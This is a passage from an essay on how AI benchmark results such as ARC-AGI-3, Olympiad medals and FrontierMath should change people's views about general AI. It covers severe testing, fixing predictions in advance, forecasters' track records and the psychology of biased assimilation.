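A medical case in Mayo's book shows how badly a weak design can mislead. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University of a statistical model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit each of them. A student reported that the model's developers had left out over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted it best. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance, a failure that the developers'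 own check could hardly have exposed.

The public games of ARC-AGI-3 would be a similarly weak test of the claim that a system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. A high score on them would be what Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test", because a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% without learning anything.

The semi-private games are a much stronger test of the same claim. ARC Prize checked that a program pressing keys at random could not get past any level after the first, even in a million moves. It also looked for games that were too alike. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably not distinct enough. A random player or a replay of the public games would very probably fail. The design can't stop a company from building thousands of its own practice games, so the test is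 less severe if such practice carries over. It is also severe only for the claim about games, because a system of the kind described by M would pass just as easily as one with broad ability.

### Fixing the test and its meaning in advance

People can easily adjust the probability of a score under N after seeing the result. A sceptic who would have said 0.1 beforehand can say 0.8 once the system has passed, and end up at 22% instead of 69%. An enthusiast can similarly discount a failure by deciding that the test was a poor one. If both write down their probabilities before the result, along with what they would conclude from a pass and from a failure, they need a reason other than the result itself to change them later.

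In December 2024, Chollet wrote that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. A much higher score would have counted against his view that o3 still lacked something important. The released o3 scored about 3%.

*ARC-AGI-3* also set its standard before any system came near it. An AI beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human efficiency in moves, averaged over private games it has not seen before. This standard defined success, but people still argued over Astra's harness. A plan therefore also has to cover how testers run the system, as Tao demanded for the Olympiad.

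Planning a test in advance doesn't guarantee that it is severe. Rubin (2025) argues that registering a plan does not help readers judge severity if researchers may depart from it, because departures raise the chance of error by an unknown amount. Mayo herself warns that stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't rule out bias. Testers who depart from a plan can limit the damage by publishing the results with and without the departure, as ARC Prize did with Astra's two scores.

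### Is "general capability" too vague for a probability?

One could object that the calculation is invalid because "broad ability" has no definite meaning. The sceptic's 20% and the enthusiast's 80% may refer to different things, and nobody can say how likely a score would be if a hypothesis were true without knowing what the hypothesis means.

Using a range instead of a single number allows for uncertainty about how likely G is, but not about what G means. A sceptic who can only say that G is between 10% and 30% likely would move to between 50% and 79% after a score with a likelihood ratio of 9.

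A better reply is to replace G with specific predictions. *Position* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators state their assumptions about capability explicitly and treat benchmark results as evidence for an inference. Someone impressed by Astra's games might predict that the same model, without further training, will match people on new puzzles in an unpublished format. Others might predict that it will finish a month-long programming project to a customer's satisfaction, or solve ten more of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős within the benchmark's limits.

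The worked example can take this form too. Suppose a system would also pass a second test, in an unfamiliar format, with probability 0.9 under G and 0.1 under N, independently of the first. Before the first result, the sceptic gives the system a 26% chance of passing the second test. After a pass with a ratio of 9, the sceptic raises that chance to 65%, and the enthusiast raises theirs from 74% to 88%. The two can then run the second test and see who was closer, or bet on it, without first agreeing on what general capability is.

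The drawback is that somebody has to choose the predictions, and even if they all come true, they may leave out what a critic means by general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* argues that the ability to innovate in unanticipated ways is critical, and that it is very unlikely any benchmark could test for it. A critic who takes this view can still say what kind of innovation would change their mind, even if they can't describe it in detail. If no result could change their mind, their doubt is about what "general intelligence" means rather than what AI systems will be able to do.

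## Whose views have benchmark results changed?

Several prominent people said publicly what they expected of AI before a famous result, and what they thought of it afterwards. Some of them changed their minds about what AI could do or how fast it was improving. It is harder to find anyone who changed their mind about whether AI had reached general intelligence.

### Chollet before and after o3 and Astra

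François Chollet said on a 2024 podcast that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet thought that language models could become more useful but would not lead to AGI, and that they drew money away from better approaches.

That December, he credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). This was a concession, because he had said such models could not adapt to new tasks. But he didn't concede that bigger language models would lead to AGI. He believed o3 was a different kind of system because it searched for solutions. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that researchers could no longer expect intelligence to come simply from making models larger.

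In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 was released, he expected leading models to saturate it in "about one year". He warned that scores would rise quickly if large companies targeted it as they had ARC-AGI-2. Users of Hacker News, a programmers' forum, quoted this forecast and his later reaction to Astra in replies to a comment by intenex. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI.

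Astra came close to 100% about six months after the release. Chollet wrote that this was "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the speed of progress would surprise many people. The factor of two refers to the wait for one benchmark, not to the general pace of AI progress. His forecast had also depended on how much companies targeted the games, so the early success could reflect faster progress than he expected, or heavier targeting.

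Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Decoder, states that Chollet also brought forward his forecast for AGI. It doesn't give the old or new date, and what he wrote on Hacker News concerns only the benchmark. There is therefore good evidence that Astra changed his view of the pace of progress, but only second-hand evidence that it changed his date for AGI. Before publication, he also reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which said the model was not AGI. TNW reported that his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

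### What Marcus conceded and what he kept

In July 2025, Davis and Marcus called the Olympiad scores "awfully impressive". But they described former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year as "pure fantasy".

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Todd points to OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. Nobody had formally validated the solution when he wrote. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

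These results came two or three months after Schmidt's year had ended. By July 2026, OpenAI had announced proofs on two well-known problems. Neither proof needed a new theory, so it is debatable whether the models were world-class mathematicians by then. Schmidt may have missed his deadline, but his forecast was much closer to the truth than "pure fantasy" suggests.

Marcus's view of AGI moved much less. A few months before OpenAI launched Astra, he predicted that there would be no AGI this decade (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). On launch day, he called Astra impressive and accepted that it was probably a genuine advance, but denied that its ARC-AGI-3 score proved AGI (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and said the key question was how robust its new ability was.

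Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built such models while playing the games. Astra's compact notes show that it uses symbols, but not that OpenAI had to build in special machinery for this, because a language model might learn to write such notes during training. People who think that larger models and more training are enough could also cite the notes as support.

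At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would succeed at ten tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might meet the criteria for one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). He had agreed to the list nearly two years earlier, so critics can't fairly accuse him of inventing a harder standard after Astra's success.

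### Mathematicians

In 2024, Terence Tao estimated that AI might be unable to solve the hardest FrontierMath problems for several years. He proved wrong, but he had no general objection to AI. Even Davis and Marcus described him as very favourable to using it in mathematical research.

Other mathematicians responded to particular solutions. Jay Pantone acknowledged that Astra had solved his Tier 4 problem in much the same way he had. Thomas Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but still complained that failures went unreported. He then chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, which records failures.

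AI researchers had been further off than Tao. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a Millennium-type problem until about 2054. If OpenAI's solution is correct, that estimate was about 28 years too late.

### Did low scores change enthusiasts' minds?

In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was AGI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called that score "conclusive disconfirmation" of his claim, adding "as if we needed it!", so the score confirmed what the writer already believed. A day after his declaration, Cowen wrote that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call o3 AGI, but he didn't say he had been wrong. He may have softened the claim for reasons unrelated to ARC-AGI-2.

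The scores of 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 had no more visible effect. When the test came out, Semafor noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently said AGI was already here. On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI. If he had already concluded this in the spring, Astra's score can't have changed his mind. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, as his post mentioned.

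Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, moved his AGI forecast earlier during the same period. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, and a few months later he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus pointed out. ARC-AGI-3 came out between the two statements. Both ranges include 2031, so his view may have changed less than it appears.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that one critic blamed the test, arguing that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low scores. Chollet replied that models at the time did well only when people built elaborate software around them, and that the software supplied the intelligence. Astra later scored 62.7% under the same scoring rule with ARC Prize's own minimal harness, which shows that a capable model could do well under that rule without elaborate software.

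After the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote that the result "may end up looking like a moon-landing moment for AI." Davis and Marcus called this preposterous because the result amounted to a 45-way tie for 27th place in a school contest. They overlooked how quickly the systems had improved, since the best public model in MathArena's test had fallen short of bronze. But "may end up looking like" is so vague that almost no outcome could prove Bubeck wrong. AI did solve research problems within a year, which supports his view that the result would matter later.

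OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at Astra's launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* noted that he made this claim before a planned stock market listing, when it was worth money to the company. The timing doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to check it against outside evidence.

### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

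*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* recounts that Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet, asked how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating". One answer is for the bettors to write down beforehand how the result would change their views.

In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which recorded his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

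Christiano expected that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his estimate to about 24% if no AI won gold. He also expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to much more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He planned somewhat smaller changes if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems.

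That is roughly what happened in 2025, when both systems reached the gold standard but failed the sixth problem. According to a comment under the post, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the outcome. He didn't add his revised probabilities to the post, so it shows only what he planned to conclude.

Yudkowsky earned what Christiano called one bit of "epistemic credit", because he had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of 1.10. Christiano had first suggested that an AI winning gold should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own. After a commenter objected, he moved this to a footnote and agreed that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the question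 to justify such a large change.

Another commenter, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, came close to predicting the 2025 result. The commenter wrote that a dedicated AI might score 35 points on an Olympiad like the one in 2015 without being remotely able to solve problem six, a combinatorics question. But the commenter was imagining a program with special methods for certain kinds of problem, so the 35 points that language models scored in 2025 are better evidence of broad ability than the same score from such a program would be.

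### Were experts generally too pessimistic?

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what later happened.

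| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Advances in language models lay behind all four surprises, so they were not independent. The participants expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

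A later panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

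Forecasters have not always underestimated progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year were about right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and a computer-use test. The exception was the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

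Progress was faster than even enthusiasts expected. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again. His forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. He expected most of the economy to continue much as normal for a while, and so far it has. His estimate of AI companies' revenue in 2026, $225 billion a year, may prove too high. A forecaster can therefore underestimate benchmark progress without underestimating all of AI's wider effects.

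### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel still expected AGI to be decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

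These dates come from before Astra and can't show how much any one score changed people's minds. But they do show that many experts still thought AGI was far off after AI had beaten their benchmark forecasts for years. Their position can be consistent, because the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster can raise their prediction for a mathematics test considerably without expecting AI to soon run a school or manage a building project. Different definitions probably also explain part of the roughly two-decade gap between the panel and Metaculus.

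Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show whose long-run views to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

### The experiment on biased assimilation

Each side in these disputes accuses the other of accepting evidence that supports its views and finding fault with the rest. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in a 1979 experiment, published as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*.

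They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the psychologists swapped which method had produced which result. A student who judged only the methods would therefore have given the same ratings whichever result each study reported.

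Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. The students tended to move towards a result after reading only a short summary of it, but many who disliked the result moved back after reading the details and criticisms. By the end, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty and opponents said they were more against it, although both groups had read equally mixed evidence.

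Later research casts doubt on this last finding. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people said their views had become more extreme, but measurements of their attitudes before and after showed little sign of it. In three large survey experiments, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later found no evidence that opposing information pushed people further towards their original view. The finding that people rate congenial studies more highly has held up better.

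People can also reasonably judge a study partly by its result. If a thermometer gives a healthy person's temperature as 45°C, the thermometer is probably broken. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that prior beliefs may properly affect how people judge new evidence. They objected to people then using evidence judged this way to become more confident in the same beliefs.

A similar experiment on AI would give enthusiasts and sceptics the same description of a benchmark, including its harness and the model's training. The researchers would then tell half of each group that the model had passed and the other half that it had failed. If sceptics called the test narrow mainly when the model passed, and enthusiasts did so mainly when it failed, that would be good evidence of biased assimilation. None of the forecasting studies above randomly varied the result.

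Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than the superforecasters about long-run threats from AI. The two groups discussed these threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The study didn't measure how people react to new AI results, and the groups may have kept disagreeing for reasons other than bias.

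### Bias or disagreement about the test?

Without such an experiment, it is difficult to show that a particular person is biased. It helps to check whether they apply the same standard to results they like and results they dislike. Someone who thinks grid puzzles reveal little about general intelligence can consistently ignore scores of both 3% and 95%, but someone who treated the 3% as decisive can't simply ignore the 95%.

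By this standard, Chollet's response to Astra looks fairly consistent. He had said in April that a rapid rise would be real progress, and he treated it as progress when it came. Tao declined to comment on competition results unless the methods were disclosed in advance, and that condition would also have applied to a result that made AI look bad.

People can also agree on the facts about a score and disagree about whether it shows AGI. The Hacker News commenter intenex found OpenAI's comparison of Astra with older models misleading, but concluded that Astra was "probably effectively AGI" because it had passed the best-known test of progress towards AGI. ARC Prize accepted the same score but refused to call Astra AGI. A list of tasks agreed in advance, like the one Marcus and Brundage drew up, might settle that disagreement, though a more accurate score wouldn't.
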